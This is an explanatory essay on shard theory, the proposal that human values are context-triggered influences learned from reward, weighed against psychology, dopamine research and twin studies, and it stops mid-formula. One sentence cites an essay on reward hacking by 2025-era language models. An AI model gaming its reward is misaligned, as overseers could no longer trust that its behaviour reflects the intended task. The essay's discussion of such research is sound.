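# Do human values form competing subsystems triggered by context? Shard theory and the evidence

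## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Shard theory is an account of how people acquire values and how those values affect decisions. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who research AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), set it out in 2022. They propose that a person has many learned influences on decisions rather than one settled ranking of what matters. Each influence is strongest in situations like those in which it once brought reward, and the influences compete when they favour different actions. Pope and Turner had AI in mind, but the claim is about human minds, and most of the evidence for and against it comes from psychology and neuroscience.

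One of their examples is a shopper who takes the long way round a supermarket to avoid the sweets aisle, as many people do. This is odd behaviour for anyone with a single fixed ranking of outcomes. If the ranking weighs sweets against health and spare time, going home with sweets ranks either above or below going home without them, and the order is the same at the shop door as in front of the shelf. The detour would then take an extra minute without changing what the shopper buys. It makes sense only if the shopper expects to want something different once the sweets are in view. Pope and Turner's explanation is that the sight of sweets strengthens a value that is weak elsewhere in the shop.

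### Reward, values and shards

In this literature, "reward" means a signal inside the brain. It comes from largely inborn circuits and strengthens whatever brain activity led up to it. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward, and a process called credit assignment determines which of the preceding thoughts is strengthened. It might be the decision to spend time with the friend or the joke that came just before the smile. Whichever thought is strengthened becomes more likely to recur when the person is next in a similar situation.

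Reward acts on a brain that is also learning to predict. The brain predicts what it will sense next and corrects its errors, and in doing so builds a world model, a learned picture of how things are and what will follow from an action. The planner is the process that uses this model to construct and compare possible courses of action. A utility function, by contrast, is a theorist's description of an agent. It ranks outcomes on a single numerical scale, which a unified rational agent would maximise. Much of the dispute is about whether anything in the brain fits that description.

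*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), the series of essays that introduced the proposal, defines a value as any contextual influence on decision-making. The definition is deliberately broad and includes both a liking for donuts and a moral principle. A person can also have a value in this sense and wish to be rid of it, as many people with a fear of spiders do. Philosophers would more naturally call these influences desires, because a person can believe that something is good without being inclined to bring it about.

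In an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, Pope said that values shape both which plans come to mind and how a person ranks them. Asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people first think of a fire crew rescuing her, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, though that too would get her out. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that plans also come to mind because they are easy or familiar, which has little to do with values. Pope partly agreed, and answered that the influences people ordinarily call values differ from others mostly in that other people approve of them and the person, on reflection, wants to keep them.

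A shard is a set of context-triggered influences that grew out of similar past rewards, and a subshard is one component of it. For example, a baby's juice shard includes the tendency to grab a pouch of juice that is in front of the baby. The parts of a shard share a history of reward but need not share a purpose. One part of a person's family shard may push the person toward plans that make the family happy, while another pushes toward plans that make the person's mother proud, and the two can lead to different choices.

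"Context" also has a technical sense, meaning the inputs that reach a brain circuit at a given moment, which include thoughts as well as the outside situation. Someone who daydreams about chocolate in a meeting is partly in a chocolate context, as far as the relevant circuits are concerned. This is plausible psychology, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an experimenter can control the room a person sits in and still not control the context.

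Pope and colleagues insist that shards are not full subagents, meaning parts of a mind that have goals of their own and pursue them by planning. They say a shard has no world model or mental workspace to itself, and they estimate that most shards optimise only as much as a bacterium or a thermostat does. Shards range from if-then reflexes to ones that query the world model and steer towards a particular future. How sophisticated shards can become is unclear even among the theory's developers. David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) describes large shards as intelligent enough to negotiate with each other and to scheme, and leaves open whether they share one picture of the world or each keep their own.

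### Four claims that can come apart

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, broke shard theory into nine theses, several of which concern only the training of AI systems. For human psychology, four claims carry the weight:

- Context triggers values, so that a given value has more influence in some situations than in others.
- Values are partly independent: one can change or fail while the rest stay as they were.
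- Values compete, pressing for different actions at the same moment.
- People learn their values from reward.

Any of these claims can hold without the others. Someone who wants a coat in January but not in July has a preference that depends on context, and a single concern with staying comfortable explains it. Checking the road before crossing and brushing one's teeth at night may be separate habits, either of which could disappear without the other, but they never compete because they never call for different actions at the same time. Hunger and fear can pull a newborn animal in opposite directions before it has learned much from reward. And a brain could learn everything it values from reward and still store the result as one undivided valuation. Evidence for one claim therefore does not establish the others, though discussions of shard theory often treat it as if it did.

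Shard theory describes animals better than adult humans, according to one commenter in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a forum discussion that revisited Chan's theses. Adults' capacity for reflection may make them more coherent than a collection of shards would be.

### Three rival pictures

The most familiar alternative to shard theory is a single agent with one utility function. Udell considers the two compatible. A complete ranking of possible worlds is far too big for a brain to hold, so Udell suggests that the brain holds a few terms of it, each as a shard. On this view, shards that bargained perfectly would together behave much like a utility maximiser, and people fall short of that limit by degrees. Pope and colleagues instead consider a utility function the wrong kind of object to describe values, because it grades options and stays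 constant, whereas values push for or against options and vary with context.

A second view divides the mind into subagents. Kaj Sotala describes a mind with many independently acting components, each of which may have its own goals and beliefs. Sotala also allows a weaker reading, in which the "parts" are passive sets of beliefs that one system consults one at a time. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (akrasia is acting against one's better judgement) discusses a problem for the stronger reading, which is that many ways of combining several agents' preferences yield no consistent ordering. Suppose three subagents decide by majority how to spend an evening. One ranks rest above work above company, another ranks work above company above rest, and the third ranks company above rest above work. Rest then beats work, work beats company, and company beats rest, each by two votes to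 one. A person governed this way could keep switching between the options without settling on one. People mostly don't, so anyone who believes in subagents needs to explain what coordinates them. Shard theorists need to explain this too, and "bidding", their word for the process, is so far a metaphor.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, instead distinguishes mainly between what the brain learns and what it inherits. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes assigns more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and amygdala, to a Learning Subsystem whose outputs are useless early in life and improve with experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem make up most of a Steering Subsystem, which the genome builds. The Steering Subsystem sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem and can also act alone.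 Mice, for example, apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and another, wired directly to it, that makes them run. The steering circuits have no access to concepts such as debt or popularity, so an explicit goal like getting out of debt must come from inborn drives and learned content together.

Chan's summary contrasted this picture with shard theory, saying that Byrnes treats social instincts and complex drives such as disgust and awe as inborn, while shard theorists allow only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions to be inborn. Byrnes replied that the contrast was confused, and more or less endorsed the restriction Chan had attributed to shard theorists. In Byrnes's account, the facial and bodily reaction of disgust is inborn, but the concept of disgust belongs to the learned world model. The situations that provoke the reaction are also learned,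 apart from some tastes and smells that may trigger it directly. Chan added a note to the summary pointing readers to the correction. The two views are therefore closer than they first looked, and differ over how rich the inborn signals are. Byrnes's picture could also be right together with either of the other two, because separating inherited from learned circuits does not settle whether the learned ones contain one valuation or many.

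### How much of it is new

The series of essays by Pope, Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith began in July 2022. The *Shard Theory* index on LessWrong, the forum that hosted them, dates the central essay on human values to 4 September. Pope told AXRP why people seemed the right thing to study. He said the best way to reproduce something without fully understanding it is to repeat the process that made it. For example, a painter copying a painting may preserve the texture of the brushwork, which a photograph loses.

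One reviewer on the forum accepted most of the theory as true or nearly true, but complained that hardly any of the true part is original. The reviewer argued that work on predictive processing (the view that the brain runs on constant prediction of its own inputs) and on multi-agent minds had already described it, and that the theory's new vocabulary made that work harder to find. The complaint has substance, since similar ideas appear in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, which was in circulation by December 2018. It presents motives as subprograms that each track some variable, such as hunger or social status, and signal an error when it departs from the desired state. It tentatively suggests that utility functions suit these subsystems better than whole minds. It also predicts that people should look most like unified agents in narrow domains, such as trading stocks for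 money, and least so when money, free time and friendship are all at stake, where the rate at which they trade one for another shifts with the situation. Sotala (2019), in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, likewise argued that many of the forum's foundational essays went wrong by assuming that humans are agents.

So partial independence and competition were old ideas by 2022. Shard theory's distinctive claim is that each influence comes from particular past rewards and is strongest in situations like those where the rewards occurred. In the 2018 model, the common signal is prediction error, and reward enters only through bodily responses. The reviewer thought the novel parts of shard theory were mostly confused, which is a good reason to test them separately from the inherited ones.

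### Why behaviour alone does not settle it

Fabien Roger, commenting on the central essay, asked what the idea of shards adds. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contains a value network that estimates how good a board position is. A similar network in the brain, taking the person's whole situation as input and trained by inborn rewards, would come to value things differently in different situations, because neural networks often learn to depend on context. Roger could not find a prediction that distinguished this single network from a collection of shards.

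Choices that vary with context refute only the idea that a person has one fixed ranking of options. A fixed ranking gives each option *a* a number *U*(*a*). If the ranking can depend on the context *c*, the number becomes *U*(*a*, *c*). For any person, however erratic, we can set *U*(*a*, *c*) to 1 for the option they choose in context *c* and to 0 for every other option. A single agent that maximises *U* will then make exactly the same choices. The supermarket detour is also consistent with a unified agent. If the agent foresees that the sweets aisle will change its ranking and lead to a choice it ranks low at the door, it will also walk round the aisle.

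A function built after the fact to fit every choice explains none of them, and shards can be misused in the same way. Pope and colleagues argue that their theory does rule some things out. Their example is an invented claim that tall sunflowers make people timid. They say no ordinary history of reward would produce that effect, so no such shard exists. A reader replied that one could easily make up such a history from pleasant associations with nature and calm places. When asked for falsifiable predictions, one of the theory's proponents conceded that it permits a wide range of values, because shards depend so closely on each person's past, and said the best way to refute it is to disprove its assumptions. The theory would fail if the brain turned out not to learn by reinforcement, or if evolution had built most motives as ready-made modules.

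Three kinds of finding would give better evidence than a record of choices about whether values are partly independent and whether they compete. Whether reward formed them is a separate question, which we can answer only by studying how they developed.

Damage, a drug or training might change one motive and leave the others intact in the same situation, which separate subsystems would easily explain. A single valuation system could produce the same result by losing one of its inputs, as when a person with a heavy cold loses interest in food because they can't smell it. The result is therefore evidence for separate subsystems only if the person loses the motive but can still perceive its object and knows what it is.

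A part of the mind might also fail to use what another part demonstrably knows. An agent with one world model and one valuation should use everything it knows when making a choice. Pope and Turner expect simple reflexes to run without consulting the world model, so a habit that doesn't respond to new information is consistent with their theory. But a motive that makes elaborate plans from beliefs the rest of the person has given up would favour the view that people have subagents with their own world models.

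Finally, two incompatible tendencies might be active at the same time. Competing subsystems would be better supported if two actions were under way in the nervous system at once, each growing or fading with its own triggers, when the body could carry out only one. Having several options in view is not enough, because a unified agent can do that while it compares them. Two simultaneous actions would also count against Sotala's weaker reading, in which a single system consults its sets of beliefs in turn and so should switch between tendencies rather than have both at once.

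## How reward is said to build a value tied to a situation

Pope and Turner use a story about a baby and a pouch of apple juice to explain how values form. They call it speculation, but it is their fullest account of how past rewards could tie a value to particular situations.

In shard theory, the brain learns in two ways, from prediction errors and from reward. It makes predictions over several timescales at once. Pope said on the AXRP podcast that some concern what the eyes will see in the next second or so, while others probably concern whether the body will soon fall ill. Pope and Turner also assume that the fine wiring of the cortex starts out mostly random, so the genome can't install a liking for juice directly.

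### From a reflex to a plan

Suppose the genome builds a circuit that releases reward whenever a hungry baby tastes sugar. The baby happens to pick up a pouch of juice and sips from it, and the reward strengthens whatever its brain was doing just before. After a few repetitions, the baby reflexively moves an arm towards a pouch in the middle of its visual field. At this stage, another pouch behind the baby would not change its behaviour, because nothing in its brain represents what is out of sight.

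Meanwhile, prediction gives the baby a rough model of the room. At some point the model includes a juice pouch behind the baby, who turns round by chance, sees the pouch and grabs it. The reward now strengthens turning round as well as grabbing in situations where the baby believes there is juice behind it. This is the key step in this account, because the behaviour is now triggered by a belief about juice instead of the sight of it.

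Planning needs little extra machinery. By this time the baby can predict the effects of many movements, because the brain has been learning what its own commands do. A tendency to make any movement that the baby predicts will bring juice into view will often lead to reward, so it grows stronger too. Chains of such tendencies become plans with several steps. Other rewards are building other values in the same months, and a baby who keeps turning between the juice and a friendly adult reaches neither. Pope and Turner suppose that continued hunger slightly penalizes this dithering and trains the planner to settle on one course.

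Psychologists would recognise much of this as shaping, the gradual training of complex behaviour out of simple behaviour. The link to situations is the weak point. Pope and Turner cite their intuitions about reinforcement learning, introspection and their observations of human behaviour to support the claim that a value is strongest where reward built it. They say they also have theoretical arguments, but they don't set them out. Sugar is also an easy case, because an inborn circuit could plausibly detect it. When someone is embarrassed the day after sending a drunken text message, the embarrassment seems to act as a penalty, yet no inborn circuit could recognise an embarrassing text message. Pope and Turner admit they don't know how the brain calculates that penalty.

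### Why the value is about juice

On this account, the baby learns to value juice itself, not as a means of getting reward. Turner argues for this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), using the example of going for pizza with friends after work. The taste releases reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led there, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby or the movement that takes out a wallet. Reward can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the person was already having them. The thoughts that guided the baby's hand were about a pouch, not reward, so the resulting value is about pouches. On AXRP, Pope compared reward to a chisel, in that it shapes a person's values without being what they aim at.

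Suppose an adult who likes juice is offered a wire that stimulates the sugar circuit directly. The adult's world model correctly predicts that people with such a wire drink less juice, so the juice value counts against accepting the wire, even though it would produce plenty of the reward that built the value. A fondness for friends or dogs counts against it in the same way. If this is right, people did not need to evolve a special safeguard against stimulating their own reward circuits.

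Most people do refuse something similar. In the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment, a machine offers a lifetime of wonderful experiences, none of them real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites two surveys in which 84 and 71 per cent of respondents were against plugging in. The answers depend heavily on the wording. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* discusses a survey by Dan Weijers in which only 16 per cent of 79 people would plug into Nozick's machine, but 54.5 per cent of 82 people given a reworded version said that a stranger should choose the machine life. Weijers had earlier blamed the usual refusal on status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are (*Intuitive biases*, 2011). Shard theorists could answer that the respondents' own friends and projects are safe if a stranger plugs in, so their values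 give them less reason to object. The surveys fit both explanations and are weak evidence for either.

But those who have already felt the stimulation may come to value it. In experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner began in the 1950s, rats with electrodes in certain parts of the brain pressed a lever for more current until they were exhausted, and ignored food and water. Schermer's *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* discusses a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who was very happy with deep brain stimulation (treatment through implanted electrodes) although it had not reduced her symptoms. The juice story allows for such cases because once a lever press has produced reward, credit assignment strengthens lever-pressing as it would any other action. So Turner recommends keeping cocaine away from children until they can foresee what addiction would do to them. On this account,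 people turn down the wire because they can predict its effects before they try it, which the rats could not do.

### Could a person come to pursue reward itself?

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which strengthen successful actions without using a model of the world to look ahead. But people do look ahead, especially when a decision matters, so they could also pursue reward by choosing the outcome they predict will be most rewarding. Someone who worked out what their rewards had in common could aim at that directly, as a rich hedonist who travels in search of any "new experiences" may partly do. On this view, people fall short of maximising reward mainly because they are bad at estimating it, and better reasoners should come closer.

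Turner accepts part of this. If someone sits down to eat while thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be, the first bite will strengthen that thought. Values of this kind, which Pope and Turner call hedonic shards, can therefore grow alongside the others. Turner suspects that most people, unless they were really hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. But people with hedonic shards usually have other values too. By the time someone understands reward well enough to pursue it single-mindedly, they already care about many other things and can foresee losing them. In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner gave up this argument from timing for language models, which have read about reward before anyone trains them with it. Turner still thought it seemed to apply to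 people, who care about their friends long before they hear of a reward system.

The argument from timing works better against a love of reward signals than against a love of pleasure. A toddler who knows nothing about reward circuits still knows that some things taste nice, and often thinks "this will be yummy" just before a sip of juice. If credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before the reward, the toddler should start to care about enjoyment about as early as about juice. Turner doesn't equate pleasure with the brain's reward signal and says he doesn't know how they are related. So the account explains why people value things besides pleasure, but leaves open how much of their motivation comes from pleasure.

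### A worked example

A standard learning rule shows how past reward can tie a tendency to a situation. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the rule in 1972 to describe how animals learn which cues go with reward. Each cue has a strength *V*. After every trial, the strength of each cue that was present changes by

Δ*V* = *α*(*λ* − Σ*V*)

where *α* is the learning rate, *λ* is the size of the reward and Σ*V* is the total strength of all the cues present. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the part of the reward that the cues did not lead the animal to expect.

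Suppose the baby always drinks juice in the kitchen, so two cues are present each time: the kitchen and the sight of the juice. Both cues start at zero and have a learning rate of 0.2, and the reward is 1.

| Trial | Prediction error | Gain for each cue | Strength of each cue | Strength of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.072 | 0.392 | 0.784 |

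After three trials, juice in the kitchen has a pull of 0.784. Juice in the garden and the kitchen without juice each have half that, 0.392. With more trials, each cue approaches 0.5 and the pair approaches 1. The baby now wants juice more in some places than in others. A list of numbers and one rule for updating them produce this preference, without a juice module that the kitchen switches on. The example shows how values could depend on context, but it gives no reason to think they are independent of each other or compete.

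Shard theory isn't committed to this rule or any other, but the choice matters because different rules predict different effects of a person's history. Suppose the baby has drunk so much juice elsewhere that the sight of it already has a strength of 1. When the baby then drinks juice in the kitchen, the prediction error is zero, so the kitchen gains no strength, however often the baby drinks there. Psychologists call this blocking and have observed it in animals since the 1960s. A cruder rule, under which every reward adds 0.2 to each cue present, would also give one cue half the pull of two, but it would not produce blocking. If the brain learns from prediction errors, then "strongest where it was rewarded" is only roughly true, because a person can be rewarded many times in a place without that place adding anything to the value.

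Turner also denies that shards are predictions of reward, which is how psychologists usually interpret *V*. In Turner's view, past rewards shaped the shard, which now pushes a person towards cake or juice without predicting anything. The two views are hard to tell apart from behaviour. For example, someone might still feel drawn to a slice of cake despite knowing that an operation has ruined their taste for it. A leftover tendency would explain the pull, but so would a stored prediction, because under the Rescorla–Wagner rule the prediction falls only after some disappointing slices.

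### Dopamine as a teaching signal

Dopamine is the best candidate for the strengthening signal. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes a long-standing model in which dopamine neurons fire more when an experience beats expectations and go quiet when it disappoints. The model uses temporal difference learning, which extends prediction error from whole trials to successive moments. Ignoring any discount for delay, the error at each moment is the reward received plus the change in predicted reward since the previous moment. If the baby from the example crawls from a hallway, where predicted reward is 0, into the kitchen and finds juice, predicted reward rises to 0.784. This produces an error of 0.784 before the baby has tasted anything, and the error can strengthen the decision to crawl that way.

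Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for the circuit that does this subtraction in mice. After presenting an odour, they used a flash of light, instead of water, to activate the mice's dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in reward learning. D1 neurons, a class of neurons there, came to respond to the odour as they would if it predicted a natural reward. The team then stimulated D1 neurons in mice that had learned nothing about the task. The dopamine neurons fired in a burst and then fell below their normal rate, in effect subtracting what had just happened from what was happening now. The ability to compute the error therefore seems to be present before any learning.

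This supports part of the juice story. An inborn circuit appears to turn events into a teaching signal, and artificial stimulation can replace the sugar. The signal affects choices as well as reactions to odours. In *Midbrain dopamine activity produces …*, Pan Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) had mice learn by trial and error with light stimulation as their only reward, and the mice kept adjusting their choices to get it. Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), in *Dopamine and learning*, discuss another study in which dopamine drove learning by producing a prediction error, not just by making the reward seem better.

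Prediction error is no longer the only account of what dopamine signals. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that dopamine supports learning about causes. On their model, as The Transmitter explains, the brain looks back from an important event to see which cues preceded it. That resembles how Pope and Turner describe credit assignment, so shard theory is probably compatible with either model. A direct test favoured prediction errors. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), Qian, Burrell and colleagues gave mice extra rewards beyond those that followed a cue. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in anticipation after the original cue, and their dopamine response to it shrank. When a separate cue announced the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. The causal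 model does not predict this pattern, but temporal difference learning does, provided that the mice also form expectations about the gaps between trials. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed the causal model, told Mesa that the newer circuit findings don't entirely rule it out, and The Transmitter reports that some researchers still think dopamine signals salience or novelty.

Shard theorists welcome the finding that the gaps between trials matter, because they count thoughts as part of the context. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on the mouse study, concludes that the same reward teaches an animal different things depending on what the animal believes is happening. The juice story needs something like this to be true, because in it, reward strengthens turning round only in situations where the baby believes there is juice behind them.

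Other findings fit less well. Pope and Turner assign the world model to prediction and values to reward, but *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (2025) reviews evidence that dopamine prediction errors also help animals learn which events go together, regardless of the events' value. The two kinds of learning may share a signal. If reward is a chisel, it should affect behaviour only through the lasting changes it makes, but *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that bursts of dopamine also drive an animal's responses at the time. The paper notes that researchers usually take a trained response to reflect how much reward the animal expects. If people worked that way too, predicted reward would push behaviour directly, which Turner denies.

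Credit assignment is the least settled part. A reward often comes well after the choice that led to it, so the brain must keep some trace of the choice. In mice, cortical neurons that send signals to the nucleus accumbens could provide this trace, because they fire in sequences that vary with the animal's choice and continue past the outcome. But these experiments involve simple choices and short delays. Nobody has followed a dopamine signal to the thought "there is juice behind me", let alone to a decision to spend time with family. Nathaniel Daw, a neuroscientist at Princeton, told Mesa that it remains unclear how the brain decides what a reward is worth. He said it is also unclear where the error signals go and how different areas use them. Pope and Turner assume an answer to the first question when they posit a sugar circuit, and to the second when they say that reward strengthens the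 thoughts responsible for it.

### What the story leaves out

Pope and Turner acknowledge that their theory omits several things, including learned reinforcers, which become rewarding because they have regularly come before reward. Temporal difference learning already provides a mechanism for this, since the sight of the kitchen produced a teaching signal before the baby drank anything. Pope adopted a similar idea on AXRP, where the example was a dog trainer who always makes a sound before giving a treat, until the sound itself becomes rewarding. With this addition, the theory can explain values several steps removed from any inborn reward, such as a liking for money.

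Imitation and culture are harder to explain this way. Children copy what adults do and absorb what people around them consider disgusting or admirable, often without trying it themselves. A child who has never tasted pork can be firmly averse to it. Pope and Turner could say that parents' approval rewards the copying, as it surely does sometimes. But a child can also pick up an attitude by watching and listening when nobody is paying attention, and then it is unclear which event supplied the reward.

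They also leave out moral reflection, in which people revise what they care about by thinking, without any external reward. Pope suggested on AXRP that parts of the brain assess a person's thoughts and reward or penalise them directly, and that people learn these assessments during their lives. That would bring moral reflection within the theory, but an observer could no longer list someone's rewards by watching what happened to them, and it would be very hard to show that a person holds a value that no past reward could have produced.

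## Which motives are inherited and which are learned

Pope and Turner accept that people inherit reward circuits, but they think people inherit few motives beyond these. Turner gave the main reason in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose engineers want an AI to care about trees. The AI will form a concept of a tree during training, but the engineers don't know beforehand which parts of the network will hold it, so they can't write code in advance that finds the concept and attaches a value to it. The same problem applies to genes and the brain. If the idea of death ends up in different neurons in different people, genes cannot specify a circuit that makes people afraid when they think about death.

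Turner draws the same conclusion about thoughts of family, gaining power and cheating on a partner. Genes can build detectors for sensory input, because nerve fibres from the eye or tongue arrive at predictable places. A circuit connected to the retina could respond to a cute face and trigger reward. Caring about children would then have to develop from crude signals like that one.

The argument's two premises are that learned concepts form in unpredictable places in the brain, and that an inborn circuit can affect what a person feels about a concept only if it has information about where that concept is.

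### Does the cortex start out blank?

The first premise requires only that the fine wiring of the cortex start out random. Pope and Turner took this assumption from Byrnes, who thinks the large-scale wiring is mostly or entirely innate. He compares the cortex to an untrained image-recognition network, whose designers choose which layers connect to which but set the initial connection strengths at random.

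Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist and the most persistent critic of this part of shard theory, pointed to brain-imaging studies that find that genes influence the structure of the whole cortex, including the connections between its regions. These findings rule out a cortex with no inborn plan, but they don't refute the premise, because they don't show that genes determine which neurons will represent the idea of death.

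But an inborn circuit might need only a rough location, if everyone's concept of a person forms at about the same distance and direction from the visual areas. Turner replies that people blind from birth have differently organised brains, so the circuit would be aimed at the wrong place, yet they care about others as much as anyone does. The evidence is less clear than this suggests. When people blind from birth feel model faces with their hands, brain scans show a response in roughly the region that responds to faces in sighted people. But monkeys raised without seeing any faces do not develop the usual face regions. Some concepts may therefore form in a predictable area, though that area would contain millions of neurons. Byrnes adds that people's ideas of death differ a good deal and that small children have none.

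### Reaching a concept without knowing where it is

The second premise is weaker. Newly hatched chicks follow the first suitable moving object they see, normally their mother, and learn to recognise her. Their inborn preference is crude, so they sometimes attach themselves to a person instead. One commenter on Turner's essay took this as a general method, in which genes specify a rough stand-in, here for the mother, and the stand-in trains a learned concept that later replaces it. Similarly, people may inherit a tendency to look at snake-like shapes, rather than an actual fear of snakes, and then learn to fear snakes more readily than most other things.

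Another commenter pointed out that animals regulated hunger and other needs long before they had brains that could model the world. Genes could attach goals to the bodily signals for these needs and leave the brain to learn what affects those signals. Turner found this plausible, but didn't see how it would make love of family much easier to explain.

In all these cases the genes work through the senses or the body, as Turner says they must. But they still produce much the same motive in nearly every member of a species, so "inaccessible" is misleading. Turner at first put the chance that evolution had built a detector for thoughts about other people below 4 per cent. After talking to Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he raised his estimate for direct genetic access to several such mental events to 8 per cent. He then lowered it to 3 per cent, partly because of a 1950s argument that chicks'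 pecking, which the zoologist Konrad Lorenz had considered innate, develops from movements they make inside the egg. That argument is weak support for the lower estimate, because every chick makes those movements, and a behaviour that needs practice can still be inherited if the genes ensure that the practice happens.

### The evidence from twins

Miller thought the argument was misconceived. Genes build a heart without having to locate a finished one, because natural selection keeps the variants that produce working hearts, and Miller saw no reason why a fear of death should be different. A commenter who defended Pope and Turner agreed that evolution can favour people who avoid dying, but said the question is what it changes in their development to make them do so. That answers the comparison with the heart, because a heart doesn't have to connect to anything the animal has yet to learn.

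Miller's main evidence came from behaviour genetics, which studies why people differ. Twin studies compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, genes must explain any extra resemblance between identical twins. Writing *r*ᵢ for the correlation between identical twins and *r*f for the correlation between fraternal twins, the simplest estimate of heritability is

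*h*² = 2(*r*ᵢ − *r*f)

Suppose identical twins' scores on a scale of conservatism correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at 0.3. Heritability is then 0.4, meaning genetic differences account for 40 per cent of the variation in that population. The upbringing that twins share accounts for 10 per cent, which is twice the fraternal correlation minus the identical one. The remaining 50 per cent comes from everything else, including measurement error.

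These invented numbers are close to real ones. Miller cited a 2021 review that estimated the heritability of political values at about 40 per cent, and a 2015 analysis of 134 studies that gave about the same figure for personality. A much larger 2015 analysis covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. It found that heritability averaged 49 per cent and that shared upbringing usually had a negligible effect. Miller also reported mild to moderate heritability for moral and religious values and for tastes in food and partners.

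The twin formula overstates the influence of genes if people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. It understates that influence if couples choose each other for their politics, as many do, because their fraternal twins will be more alike genetically than the formula assumes. Estimates based on measured DNA are usually lower than those from twins, partly because they miss rare variants.

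Miller also argued that shard theory conflicts with how heritability changes with age. If genes only set up a few rewards before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates, but heritability often rises. For intelligence, it goes from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. Byrnes did not find this surprising, because someone whose inborn rewards make authoritarian ideas appealing can't adopt those ideas before coming across them, and adults meet more ideas than sheltered children do. Some rewards also change as the body matures, as sexual ones do at puberty.

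### What a heritability figure means

Pope told Miller he guessed that genes explain about half the variation in most traits, including values. He said shard theory doesn't predict any particular figure, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. Turner compared this to mathematical ability, which is heritable even though genes are unlikely to contain any mathematics, since our ancestors had no use for calculus. Genes might instead affect how fast certain brain regions learn or how they are initially wired. Turner expects the heritability of biases to have similar explanations.

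In a 2024 study of more than 300 biological and adoptive families, Tobias Edwards and colleagues used genetic scores that predict cognitive performance and educational attainment. Within families, the scores also predicted social liberalism and lower authoritarianism. Genes may therefore influence political views indirectly, by affecting how people learn.

Heritability is the genetic variation in a trait divided by its total variation. It can be low for a trait that genes produce and high for one that people learn. Genes give people two hands, but the heritability of the number of hands is close to zero because most people with fewer than two have had an accident. In a society where only women wear earrings, wearing them is highly heritable because sex chromosomes predict who does it. An inborn fear that everyone had to the same degree would have no heritability.

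Twin studies therefore count against a version of shard theory in which everyone starts with the same rewards and the same learning machinery, but Pope and Turner don't defend that version. The studies can't show whether a particular motive is innate or learned through reward. For that we need a motive that appears before the animal has had any chance to learn it.

### Rats that wanted salt

An experimenter can control a rat's past rewards but can't list all of a person's. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘Wanting’*, put 12 rats one at a time in a chamber where metal levers came out of the walls. One lever, together with a sound, always came out just before salt water was squirted into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. The rats found the water, which was about three times as salty as seawater, disgusting. A second lever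 came out before sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats received the liquids regardless of what they did.

After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away when the salt lever appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it. Robinson and Berridge then injected them with two drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the researchers presented the levers without any liquid, so the rats couldn't find out that salt now tasted good.

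The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever didn't change significantly, and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not just made them more interested in levers in general. Later that day they tasted the strong salt solution again and made about 40 times as many of the tongue and paw movements that show a rat likes a taste. After several days their salt balance returned to normal, and the lever repelled them again, though less than before, even though they had not tasted the solution in between.

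This is hard to explain by past reward. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule from the juice example, with a reward of −1 for each squirt, 50 squirts would bring the lever's strength close to −1. A drug injection is not a trial, so the strength would still be about −1 the next morning and the rat should back away. It should begin to approach the lever only gradually, after tasting the salt. Shard theory has the same difficulty if every value grows out of past reward, because the rats had never been rewarded for approaching that lever. Counting salt hunger as part of the context doesn't help, since reward had not strengthened anything in that context either.

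An inborn need signal would solve the problem. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that animals learn a separate prediction for each kind of reward and weight it by current need. The value of a situation *x* is then

*V*(*x*) = Σ *m*ᵢ*V*ᵢ(*x*)

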